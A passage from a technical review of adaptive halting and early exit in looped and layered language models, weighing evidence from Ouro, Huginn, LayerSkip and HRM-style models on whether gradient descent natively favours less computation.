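where H(p) is the entropy of the halting distribution. The entropy reward equals a KL term with a uniform prior, apart from a constant, so for fixed losses the best p_n is proportional to e^(−l_n/β).

Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the first 3 trillion tokens, then lowered it to 0.05 because the pull towards the uniform prior conflicted with the task loss. At 0.05, a loop whose loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's is 2.7 times as likely. Zhu and colleagues also started with eight loops and cut the number to four after the loss became unstable.

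After training, each token exits when its accumulated halting probability reaches a threshold the user picks, so the number of loops depends on that threshold as well as on training. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, points out that Ouro's released code still runs all four loops for every token, then uses the gate to pick which loop's answer to read.

Attention makes it awkward to actually skip loops, as Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*. A token in its third loop uses results that earlier tokens stored during their own third loops, and those results don't exist for a token that stopped after two. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the stopped token's last stored results instead. With this change, the Ouro models could skip loops without retraining, and they performed about as well as with all four loops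 while using up to 30% less computation.

### Why the gate might drift to the last loop

Zhu and colleagues expect the feedback between halting probability and training to favour the last loop, because deeper loops usually have lower losses, at least up to some depth. The entropy term is meant to stop this feedback before the gate collapses.

They report no run without the entropy term, so this is a prediction. It holds only if the last loop keeps some advantage, but without the entropy term, even a lasting advantage of 0.001 nats would eventually move nearly all the probability to that loop.

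In runs with a weak prior, gates do favour later loops. In Wu and colleagues' language models, the average number of loops rose well above the prior's mean when β was 0.01. Mishra and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters and four loops, raising β slowly from zero. In the version with a separate KL term for each token and a prior that favoured early loops, most tokens at first exited at loop 4, with the exit threshold set at 0.5. As β rose, they switched rather suddenly to loop 3. That prior makes loop 4 about half as likely as loop 3, which at the final β of 0.05 gives the last loop a penalty of 0.03 nats.

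### The second stage charges for loops

After the main training, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token they measured how much the latest loop had lowered the loss, counting any increase as zero. If I is this improvement in nats, the gate's target probability of continuing is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 (I − 0.005))).

The target is 0.44 when the loop brings no improvement, 0.5 when the improvement is 0.005 nats, and 0.90 when it is 0.05 nats. The 0.005 threshold is an explicit penalty on extra loops, since the gate should continue more often than not only if the improvement is larger than that.

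The formula would discourage useless loops even with a threshold of zero. A loop that changed nothing would then have a target of 0.5, so the gate would learn to stop there half the time, and a few such loops in a row would end most computations. The expected loss doesn't discourage useless loops, so any saving from the second stage comes from the designers' formula. Since the language model's weights are frozen, this stage can't train the model to reach its answers in fewer loops.

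The target depends on the improvement from the latest loop, which is an imperfect predictor of the improvement from the next one. *CHASE*, which adapts Ouro's two stages to other looped models, uses the improvement from the next loop instead.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the second stage raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. The gate from the first stage already did clearly better than giving every question the same number of loops, so it had learned something about which questions needed more. But a simple rule that ends the looping once the internal state has nearly stopped changing came within one or two points of the best gate.

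### Geometric priors against a uniform one

Zhu and colleagues also compared the uniform prior with nine geometric priors, whose stopping probabilities λ_p ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained looped models with 776 million parameters and four loops on 20 billion tokens, using several random seeds for each prior and the same β throughout. If β was 0.1, as in the first part of Ouro's training, the implicit ponder cost ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 nats per loop.

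The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss and the smoothest training. The geometric priors ended with higher losses, and the gap widened as λ_p rose. Late in training, their losses also fluctuated more, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the gate had collapsed to early loops.

Part of the difference in loss may come from how the losses are weighted. The objective weights each loop's loss by its halting probability, and a geometric prior moves weight to the early loops, where losses are higher, so the weighted loss would rise even if every loop predicted as well as under the uniform prior. Zhu and colleagues also state that models trained with the uniform prior are more accurate for the same average number of loops. That comparison would avoid the problem, but they don't give the figures or say how many loops each model used.

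### Collapse to the first loop

Marchenko and colleagues replaced Ouro's five training stages with two and used 310 billion tokens. When they trained without a learning-rate warmup, the gate often put nearly all its probability on the first loop early in training. The later loops still ran, but their losses had almost no weight, so the model trained much like an ordinary transformer.

The table shows their runs without warmup. The highest first-loop probability is taken after the first 50 updates, and the later value is averaged over updates 5,000 to 6,000.

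| β | Highest first-loop probability | Later first-loop probability | Loss after 2,000 updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | – | 2.38 | Still collapsed when stopped at update 2,267 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 2.36 | Recovered |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.39 | Recovered |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.59 | Never collapsed |

The two runs that recovered did so by about update 1,000. Each setting had only one random seed, and the run at 0.05 was short, so it might have recovered with more training.

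After 2,000 updates, the collapsed model's text-prediction loss was between those of the two recovered models. The extra loops apparently did little to reduce the loss at that point in training, so someone watching only the loss would have missed that the model had stopped using them. Marchenko and colleagues therefore advise monitoring the halting distribution directly.

A speed prior isn't needed to explain these numbers. Suppose that loops 2, 3 and 4 all have a loss g nats higher than loop 1, as can happen when a barely trained block scrambles its own output. With a uniform prior, the best probability for the first loop is then

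p_1 = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−g/β)).

At β = 0.50, the observed peak of 0.66 corresponds to a gap of 0.88 nats. The same gap gives a peak of 0.99 at β = 0.15 and one that rounds to 1.00 at β = 0.10 and 0.05, matching the other three runs. The gap can't have been identical in all four runs, because loops that lose probability also receive less training. Still, a temporary disadvantage of just under a nat for the later loops is enough to explain the whole pattern.

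The formula also suggests why a larger β helps the gate recover. A first-loop probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 0.85 nats at β = 0.15 but only 0.28 nats at β = 0.05. As the shared block improves and the gap shrinks, the gate with the larger β therefore moves away from the first loop sooner. With the smaller β, a gap of 0.88 nats gives the later loops a total probability of about 1 in 15 million, so they get almost no training and the gate gets almost no gradient.

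Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 updates, made the collapse milder. At β = 0.15 the gate never came close to collapsing. At β = 0.05 its first-loop probability stayed near 0.9 for about 500 updates, and the gate recovered by about update 1,500. Warmup probably helps because small early updates limit how far the gate can move while the later loops are at their worst. It also changes how the block learns, so this may not be the whole explanation.

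With warmup and β at 0.15, the gate stayed stable in a much longer run. After 1.26 trillion tokens, a slightly larger model had average probabilities of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30 of halting at its first, second, third and fourth loops, for a mean of 2.75 loops. The probabilities changed by less than 0.01 over the next 200 billion tokens.

### Eight loops with little left to gain

Marchenko and colleagues also trained a model with eight loops for 124,000 updates, with β at 0.1. The loss stopped improving after the third or fourth loop, and loops 5 to 8 each changed it by about 0.01 nats or less. The gate spread its probability evenly over loops 4 to 8. This comes close to the ideal test of a native speed prior, and the gate didn't settle on the earliest good loop.

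The uniform prior explains almost all of the even spread. When β is 0.1, a difference in loss of 0.01 nats makes one loop only 1.1 times as likely as another, so the best distribution over loops 4 to 8 is nearly flat. The losses explain the low probability of the first three loops, since a loop with a loss 0.2 nats higher gets about a seventh of the probability.

The same prior could also hide a weak preference for speed. If gradient descent favoured earlier loops as strongly as a penalty of 0.017 nats per loop, loop 4 would be twice as likely as loop 8, and the spread would look uneven. A preference equivalent to 0.001 nats per loop would make loop 4 only 4% more likely, too small a difference to notice. Yet an explicit penalty of that size removed a third of the steps in Sapunov's Sudoku network. The eight-loop run is therefore evidence against a strong preference for speed, but little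 evidence for or against a weak one.

A simple, more sensitive extension would be to continue training the eight-loop model with β set to zero and warmup already complete. Any advantage the later loops still had would pull the probability towards loop 8, and a speed prior would pull it towards loop 4. Freezing the language model's weights and training only the gate would prevent feedback between the gate and those weights from affecting the result, but testing for a speed prior that acts on the shared weights would need a separate experiment.

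### A model that does its work in one loop

Mishra and colleagues ran into a different problem when they trained their small models with β fixed at 0.1. The models did all their useful computation in the first loop. Mishra and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the internal state before and after each loop, and found that the first loop changed it greatly while the next three barely changed it.

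In Marchenko and colleagues' runs, the gate had come to give the later loops little or no probability. Here the later loops had stopped doing anything, which can happen even if the gate still gives them plenty of probability. The uniform prior would then hold the average exit at about 2.5 loops, which would greatly overstate the computation the answer requires.

A model that finishes in one loop when it could use four may not be evidence for a speed prior, because the objective rewards early answers whenever the halting distribution is spread out, as it may have done for PonderNet on parity. A strong uniform prior keeps about a quarter of the weight on each loop's loss and penalizes the gate for moving probability to later loops.

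The timing of the collapse fits this explanation. Mishra and colleagues next trained with β at zero for 500 million tokens, or about 950 updates, and then raised it to 0.1 over the following 500 million. The collapse happened as soon as β began to rise. They avoided it only by raising β much more slowly, to 0.01 after 5 billion tokens and 0.05 after 20 billion.

The larger models didn't collapse this way at similar settings. Ouro's first stage used β = 0.1, and Marchenko and colleagues' run at that value returned to using all its loops. Size may partly explain the difference, since those models are about nine times as large. Mishra and colleagues also removed the normalisation that Ouro applies to the internal state between loops, which could make it easier for a block to pass its input through unchanged.

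### Exits that hardly depend on the token

Mishra and colleagues found that almost all tokens in the released Ouro models exited at loop 2 or loop 3, depending largely on the threshold, and almost none exited at loop 1. Most tokens exited at the same loop as the token before them, and jumps of two loops or more were very rare. In the models trained to write out their reasoning, a threshold of 0.3 made essentially every prompt token and about 80% of generated tokens exit at loop 2.

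A halting distribution that is much the same for every token would produce this pattern. Marchenko and colleagues' average probabilities add up to 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 1 after loops 1 to 4. A token with exactly that distribution would exit at loop 2 with a threshold of 0.3 and at loop 3 with a threshold of 0.5, so setting the threshold is much like choosing a fixed depth for all tokens.

Mishra and colleagues blame the KL term, which pulls each token's distribution over loops separately towards the uniform prior. The term penalises a confident choice of loop, whether the token needs only one loop or all four. At β = 0.05, the penalty for complete certainty is 0.05 × ln 4, or 0.07 nats.

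The gate still made some useful distinctions. The larger reasoning model solved 49% of problems on average across six tests when it used two loops for every token. With a gate threshold of 0.3, it used an average of 2.2 loops per generated token and solved 58%. This large gain came from running more than two loops on about a fifth of the tokens, but a comparison with randomly chosen tokens would be needed to show how much of it came from the gate's choices.

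The proposed fix is to apply the KL term to the average halting distribution of a whole batch of tokens. Individual tokens can then be as certain as they like, provided that the batch as a whole stays close to the prior. If P_n is the average probability of loop n across the batch, the best choice for each token is the loop with the lowest value of

l_n + β ln(P_n/π_n).

The second term depends on the loop but is the same for every token. Under a uniform prior, it penalizes a loop that receives half of all the probability by β ln 2 and favors a loop that receives 5% by β ln 5. At β = 0.05, these are 0.035 and 0.08 nats. A token whose loss falls sharply with depth is worth sending to a penalized loop, while a token with nearly equal losses at every loop goes to a favored one.

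Mishra and colleagues trained pairs of 160-million-parameter models on the same data in the same order, one with the KL term applied to each token and the other with it applied to the batch average. In a sample text, switching to the batch average raised the share of neighbouring tokens whose exits differed by at least two loops from 1.9% to 13.2% with a uniform prior, and from 0.2% to 19.2% with the prior that had shown the switch from loop 4 to loop 3. The batch-average model exited at loop 1 on "lack" in "lack of funding" and on "result" in "As a result,", where the next token is easy to guess. The evidence that exits follow difficulty comes mostly from convincing but individual examples like these.

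Both kinds of model exited, on average, near loop 3. The new term changed how many loops each token used far more than it changed the total number of loops, as expected if the losses and the prior together determine the average.

### Training with real early exits

In their standard training, Mishra and colleagues ran every loop for every token. They also tried alternating this with updates that sampled each token's exit from the model's halting distribution, stopped at that loop, and trained only on its output. The average exit moved slightly earlier, even though these updates had no KL term.

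Every other update still included the KL term, and only those updates trained the gate directly. This is therefore not a case of loops falling without a KL term, which a native speed prior would predict. The updates with real exits changed the shared weights so that answers improved at the loops where tokens stopped, including early ones. Losses at those loops were then lower in the next ordinary update, which moved halting probability towards them. Better early answers can therefore explain the slightly earlier exits.

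*CHASE* also trained its looped models with real exits. Their state-space layers carry a running summary of the text from token to token, and a skipped loop leaves a gap in that summary. Without this training, skipping could raise perplexity almost fiftyfold. After training with such gaps, the models ran about half the loops and kept perplexity within a few percent of its value with all loops. As in Mishra and colleagues' method, the updates with real exits didn't train the gate, and the final saving depended on the chosen threshold, so the saving doesn't measure any tendency of gradient descent to reduce computation.

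Other recent designs also add terms to the training objective that can affect how many loops the model uses. Pagadala describes AdaPonderLM, a 2026 model by Song and colleagues, as having a gate for each loop and an explicit ponder penalty. Mixture-of-Recursions, from Bae and colleagues, assigns each token a number of loops with a router, a small network that acts as a gate. According to Marchenko and colleagues, it needs extra balancing terms to keep the router working.

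### How the two collapses fit together

The reports of collapse to the last loop and to the first describe different moments in training. In both cases, probability moves to the loop with the lowest loss at the time, and feedback then increases that loop's advantage. At the start of training, the first loop has the lowest loss because a second pass through a nearly random block tends to make predictions worse. Later loops have lower loss once the block has learned to build on its own output.

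The halting probabilities in Marchenko and colleagues' runs are consistent with such a reversal. The early peaks imply an advantage of about 0.9 nats for the first loop. By updates 5,000 to 6,000, the first-loop probabilities of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20 imply an advantage of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 nats for the later loops, if those loops are about equally good. The long run, with average probabilities of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30, implies an advantage of about 0.10 nats for the last loop over the first. These estimates come from the formula for the best halting distribution, which treats all tokens alike, but they agree well across very different values of β.

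A uniform prior therefore reduces computation at some times and increases it at others. The next table gives the average number of loops under the best halting distribution for two made-up sets of losses. Later loops are slightly better in the first set (2.10, 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00) and worse in the second (5.00, 5.05, 5.10 and 5.15).

| β | Average loops when later loops are better | Average loops when later loops are worse |
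|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

As β grows, both averages move towards 2.5, the mean of the uniform prior. The prior therefore shortens computation when the task favours the last loop and lengthens it after a collapse to the first. A trained model that averages 2.7 loops out of four may look economical even though its losses favour using all four. In such a model, the uniform prior acts as an implicit ponder cost, although it assigns every loop the same probability.

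Of these results, the early collapse most resembles a native speed prior, but the recoveries are evidence against that interpretation. After 2,000 updates, the collapsed model and the recovered ones had nearly the same loss, so the recovered models could have stayed with one loop at that stage with little increase in loss. The KL term drew them back towards the later loops, and any preference for speed was too weak to prevent it. Their probability for the first loop then fell below the uniform prior's 25%, to 11% and 14%, because the later loops had become more accurate.

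Of these studies, Mishra and colleagues' comes closest to training with free steps, in about 950 updates at β = 0. These updates came early in training, when differences in loss between loops were still changing quickly, and the paper reports the collapse that followed but not where tokens exited before it. The smallest β in Marchenko and colleagues' sweep was 0.05, and Zhu and colleagues offer only an argument about what would happen without the entropy term. If that argument is right, a long run at β = 0 would end with tokens exiting at the last loop, provided the gate first overcame the tendency to collapse to the first loop.

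## Early-exit models: whether answers are ready early when nobody asks

A network can stop early without a halting unit. In the Ouro models, ending the loop once the internal state had nearly stopped changing worked almost as well as using the learned gate. Engineers use similar rules, with a threshold they choose, to skip the later layers of ordinary networks.

The saving depends on that threshold, so a better question about gradient descent is whether answers are ready early in a network whose loss depends only on its final output. Developers train most language models this way, and reaching an answer early does not by itself lower the loss. Reading out an answer after every layer is therefore close to the test suggested earlier for a speed prior in a network's main weights.

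### From confidence thresholds to LayerSkip

BranchyNet, an image classifier from 2017, had side branches at several depths and stopped at the first one that gave a confident enough answer. The Depth-Adaptive Transformer (2020) applied the idea to machine translation, with a separate output layer at each depth. CALM (2022) refined the stopping rule, for instance by setting a threshold on the model's confidence in its next word. All three used extra losses at the early exits, so the training objective rewarded early answers.

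Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, first tested Llama 1 7B, a 32-layer model trained without such losses. They gave it a programming problem and applied its final output layer to the internal state after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. On average, the model needed 23.45 layers to reach its final choice of token, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. It needed all 32 layers to predict the word "for" at the start of a loop, even though that word looks easy to predict. Another token was the top choice at layer 7, lost that place between layers 22 and 26, then regained it. These results come from a single prompt, but they fit the team's view that networks spread their work over all their layers by default.

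LayerSkip changes the training in two ways. Layer dropout skips layers at random, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to 10% or 20% at the last, which makes the network rely less on its last layers. An early-exit loss scores the answers read from earlier layers as well as the last, using the same output layer for each. The weights on these losses add up to 1 and grow roughly with the square of the depth. The objective therefore has the same form as the expected loss described earlier, with a halting distribution that the designer fixes.

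When the trained model writes text, its early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them all at once. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast in the main tests.

### Accuracy halfway through the network

Elhoushi and colleagues continued training several Llama models with LayerSkip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the last and middle layers. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, while TriviaQA requires a written answer.

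| Model and test | Ordinary, last layer | Ordinary, middle layer | LayerSkip, last layer | LayerSkip, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.0 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.2 | 49.2 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5 | 27.6 | 60.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 58.5 | 0.6 | 56.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 14.8 |

The Llama 2 13B result is the best evidence here that answers can be ready early. Its ordinary training did not reward early answers, yet half its layers were enough to reach most of its final accuracy on MMLU. But an MMLU answer is a single token chosen from four options. On TriviaQA, where the model must pick each token from its whole vocabulary and one wrong token can spoil the rest, the middle layers of the ordinary models were almost useless.

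A network may have already worked out an answer by a middle layer, even if reading the output from that layer gives a poor one. On a selection of books, the middle layer of the ordinary Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of about 269,000, roughly twice what uniform guessing over its 128,000 or so tokens would give. This suggests that the output layer is misreading the internal state. LayerSkip's gains may therefore come partly from making existing answers readable, and only partly from moving the computation earlier.

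In a smaller experiment, Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got about 86% of the commands exactly right, but none when they removed its later layers. With LayerSkip, it got more than three quarters right at layer 12, though its accuracy at the last layer was about three points lower. Twelve layers were therefore enough for most of the commands, but ordinary fine-tuning had not produced usable answers at that depth.

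Training 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on more text lowered perplexity at the last layer, as expected, but sharply raised it at the middle layer. Early-exit losses prevented the rise, and layer dropout reduced it. A native speed prior should have lowered the middle layer's perplexity, unless answers were still forming early but in a format increasingly different from the one the output layer decodes.

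The same trend appears across generations of models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, used a stopping rule based on how closely each layer's output matches the last layer's, which no real system can know in advance. On MMLU, the largest share of layers the rule could skip while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy was 4.7% for Llama 2 7B, 0.2% for Llama 3 8B, 0.1% for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen2-7B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception at 7.3%.

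These savings are far below the quarter that seemed possible for Llama 1, partly because the rule requires a close match, not just the same top token. Still, Wei and colleagues found that further pretraining and fine-tuning tend to make a model less suitable for early exit. They attribute the trend to better training methods and designs, which leave fewer redundant layers.

### Whether harder inputs use more layers

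Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's probabilities for the current token but had little effect on its predictions for later ones. From about the middle onwards, the layers seem to adjust those probabilities and no longer work out results for later use.

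The later layers still do useful work, because the training loss depends on the exact probabilities and their adjustments lower it. Comparing models of different depths gives better evidence about a speed prior, meaning a tendency of gradient descent to favour finishing early. Csordás and colleagues trained simple linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 1.5B version, which has 28. Each layer of the smaller model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the larger one. If gradient descent favoured finishing early, the larger model should have reached the smaller one's halfway state by about layer 14, but it reached it at around layer 24. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also from 2025, similarly reports that the number of layers doing substantial work grew with model size but stayed a stable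 share of the total.

When a network spreads its computation over however many layers it has, that is evidence against a strong native speed prior. It is consistent with a network that has no bias toward using fewer or more layers, or with one in which many small steps give a slightly lower loss than a few large ones.

Two studies found no sign that language models use fewer layers on easy inputs than on hard ones, as they would if they finished each input as soon as they could. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later predictions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question combined, although they used only 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* reports similar depth on everyday language questions, school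 arithmetic and competition mathematics.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found some differences with a more controlled task. Each model read short stories that listed family relations, and had to combine two to ten of them to name how two people were related. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. Fine-tuning on the task made the effect clearer, especially when the training was not constrained to preserve the model's general language ability.

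Some of this disagreement comes from the measurements. Curth and colleagues examined a single answer token, while the two studies that found no effect averaged over whole answers. Two other papers also report that depth use varies with the task:

- *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. On multiple-choice questions, the models picked out the valid options in early layers and chose among them later.
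- *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that the shallow ones mattered most when the test compared the likelihoods of given answers. Reasoning and writing text also needed the middle and deep layers.

Even a clear link between difficulty and depth would not establish a speed prior. To combine three family relations, a network must first combine two of them and leave enough layers to add the third. The weights for the first combination therefore have to be in fairly early layers, and as a side effect, a question with only two relations is finished there.

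The training objective also matters. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems and found, in four examples, that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was strongest in a model that reuses its layers and when training scored only the answers. Predicting the question text, which is largely unpredictable, seemed to take up layers the models could otherwise use for calculation.

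### Accuracy by loop

In looped models, the output layer can be applied to the state after every loop, though the result may not be a good answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on its answers after every loop, so the objective rewarded correct early answers. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter version, in percent. The last two rows are for the "Thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning on competition problems.

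| Test | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| OlympiadBench (Thinking) | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 (Thinking) | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and the fourth adds little. The Thinking model nearly fails at loop 1, probably in part because its answers are long and small errors at each token accumulate. Mishra and colleagues measured a similar effect in the base model. Going from four loops to two lowered its average from 67.9% to 62.9% on four multiple-choice tests, but from 64.2% to 35.8% on four tests with written answers.

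Mishra and colleagues also tried stopping Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a two-loop model without early-exit training, after its first loop. It produced degenerate text and its scores fell to zero. Ouro's Thinking model does just as poorly after one of its four loops. The fairer comparison is after two loops, when it is also at half depth, and there it solved 60% of the OlympiadBench problems. The models differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that usable answers at half depth come from early-exit training.

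Running more than the four loops used in training made the answers worse. By loop 8, the smaller base model had dropped to 64.5% on MMLU, and the larger Thinking model had fallen from 76.4% to 39.3% on OlympiadBench. A halting unit allowed to run that long could therefore improve its answers by stopping sooner, even if training didn't reward speed.

*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that an exit gate reduced the computation that Ouro, a looped model, used on competition mathematics, but that at equal computation Ouro was still less accurate than a model without loops.

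### Stopping when the state settles

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters and no halting unit (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). Two layers read the input, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the answer. The repeated block updates a state that starts as random numbers, and it receives the input again at every loop. During training, they drew the number of loops at random, with a mean of about 32, and computed the loss only on the answer after the last loop.

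In use, the model stops looping once the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive loops falls below 0.0005. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56. On MMLU, the model took 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, so how quickly a prediction settles does not match how easy people would find the question. Looped models usually process many tokens together, so a token that stops early does not automatically save time. *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) regrouped the tokens after every loop and achieved 83% to 96% of the possible speedup on Huginn.

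Huginn's training comes closer than Ouro's to putting no penalty on extra steps, because nothing in the objective depends on when the model stops. It also rarely trained the model to answer very early. The formula used to draw loop counts at random implies that about one training batch in seven used 16 loops or fewer, and fewer than one in fifty used eight or fewer. Yet on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy was 47% after one loop, 85% after four, 92% after eight and 94% after 32. On school arithmetic problems, the model got almost nothing right with one loop and between 35% and 42% right with 32, depending on how strictly the answer format was scored.

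The early answers on SciQ could reflect a native speed prior, but two features of the training also favour them. The model had to give good answers after both 20 and 60 loops, which encourages the repeated block to settle into a stable state. A process that settles usually makes its largest changes first. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues also calculated gradients through only the last eight loops, so training could not directly reward anything the block did before then. This puts long chains of computation at a disadvantage.

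In an earlier training run, Huginn learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its perplexity was the same after 1 loop as after 32. One loop, the minimum the design allows, was therefore enough, even though training used no gate or KL term. But the loss was worse than in the final run, where the model did use the loops after the team changed the normalisation and lowered the learning rate. Geiping and colleagues consider the earlier result a local minimum. The state starts as noise, so ignoring it is an easy way to reduce the loss early in training.

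*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) skips Huginn's first loops instead of its last. Running only the last four of the 32 loops gave the same prediction as running all 32 in 95.4% of cases, slightly more often than the first eight did in a version trained to exit early. So an answer that appears only at the end doesn't prove that the network needed all the earlier loops.

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues explicitly aimed to make the model's state settle. Their small looped transformer stops when the largest change to its state in one loop is less than a tenth of the state's largest value. It solved 94% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and took more loops when more cells were empty. A successor, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), keeps the state at a constant length so that it can't grow without limit.

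The model settles faster when each loop shrinks the remaining change more strongly. Reducing the change tenfold takes four loops if each loop halves it, but 22 if each loop removes only a tenth of it. Movahedi and colleagues found that the model did better when it started with strong shrinkage. The typical value of the parameters that control shrinkage was almost the same after training as before. Some of the model's speed therefore comes from the designers' initial settings, as with the starting bias of a halting unit.

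Movahedi and colleagues tested their model on tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. A known fast method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces a series of 128 to one in seven rounds. The model's computation grew faster with length than this method requires, even though training scored its answers at regular intervals before it settled. The fast method may be hard for such a network to learn, but if so, any native speed prior was too weak to overcome the difficulty.

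## Stopping learned by reinforcement, in loops and in written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also train a halting unit by treating stopping as an action. The network stops or continues, then receives a reward that depends on its answer. Training makes choices that led to above-average rewards more likely. Language models that write out their reasoning can learn when to stop in the same way, because ending the text is one of their possible actions.

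If the reward is the negative of the loss, the average update is the gradient of the expected loss. This loss has no term for running time, so only another part of the algorithm could penalise steps.

### Where a charge for steps can hide

Many algorithms use a discount factor, which multiplies a reward by γ (gamma) once for every step before it arrives. With γ at 0.99, a correct parity answer worth 1 is worth 0.92 after 8 steps and 0.74 after 30, so the discount acts as an implicit ponder cost. It has the opposite effect on negative rewards. A penalty of 0.5 for a wrong answer shrinks to 0.18 if the answer comes 100 steps later, so a network can gain by delaying wrong answers.

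A cap on length penalises slow computation if an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The penalty hardly affects a network that stops far below the cap, but it can be severe for one that often reaches it.

The least obvious penalty on length comes from averaging. Many algorithms for training language models divide each response's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. Training then treats a correct answer of 500 tokens as twice as good as a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, and a wrong answer of 500 tokens as twice as bad as a wrong answer of 1,000. Averaging therefore acts as an implicit ponder cost on correct answers, but it rewards length in wrong ones.

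### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its successors

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains HRM, a looped network with 27 million parameters, on Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test. After each step, the network gives a complete answer and two scores, one for halting and one for continuing. It halts when the halting score is higher, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. In training, the target for the halting score is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The target for the continuing score is the larger of the two scores at the next step. The method has no discount and no ponder cost.

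Even so, HRM averaged fewer than two of 16 possible steps when training on very hard Sudoku puzzles (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*). This resembles a native speed prior, but the training itself favours early answers. Each step has its own loss and weight update, and no gradient passes back to earlier steps, so the network learns to get as close to the solution as it can in a single step.

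The scores are also slightly biased towards halting, even when another step would do no harm. Their formula keeps them below 1, so if an answer is correct and will stay correct, the target for halting is exactly 1 while the target for continuing might be 0.98. This bias works like a small implicit ponder cost. Wang and colleagues don't discuss it, but they did counteract early halting by sometimes imposing a random minimum number of steps.

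ARC Prize's independent analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, supports the view that this kind of training leads the model to do more of its computation in the first step. Training with up to 16 steps instead of one raised single-step accuracy at test time by more than 15 percentage points. Running more steps at test time made less difference.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops the score for continuing. Its halting unit only predicts whether the current answer is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle once the predicted chance exceeds one half. Accuracy on the Sudoku puzzles went from 86.1% to 87.4% with this change, which was not a significant difference. The rule saves computation by design, because it stops at the first answer that is probably right even if later answers would be just as good. Short runs under this rule are therefore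 not evidence about whether gradient descent itself favors less computation.

In both models, halting saves computation only during training. At test time they run all 16 steps, as do two successors, from *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, let HRM halt at test time as well. Its accuracy did not improve, and it did best when it ran the maximum number of steps.

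In *Think Before You Paint* (2026), which uses a similar network to guide an image generator, halting cut the network's training time from 72 hours to 26. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM generalised significantly worse without halting, probably because it spent too long on the same puzzles. ARC Prize found that halting changed HRM's accuracy by only a few percentage points compared with a fixed 16 steps.

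Some descendants do halt at test time. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) offers halting as an option and reports that using the halting score alone works about as well as using it with the score for continuing. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), a small language model, adds 0.35 to the halting score at test time to encourage earlier stopping, so any computation this saves results from a design choice.

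### Random stopping on binary addition

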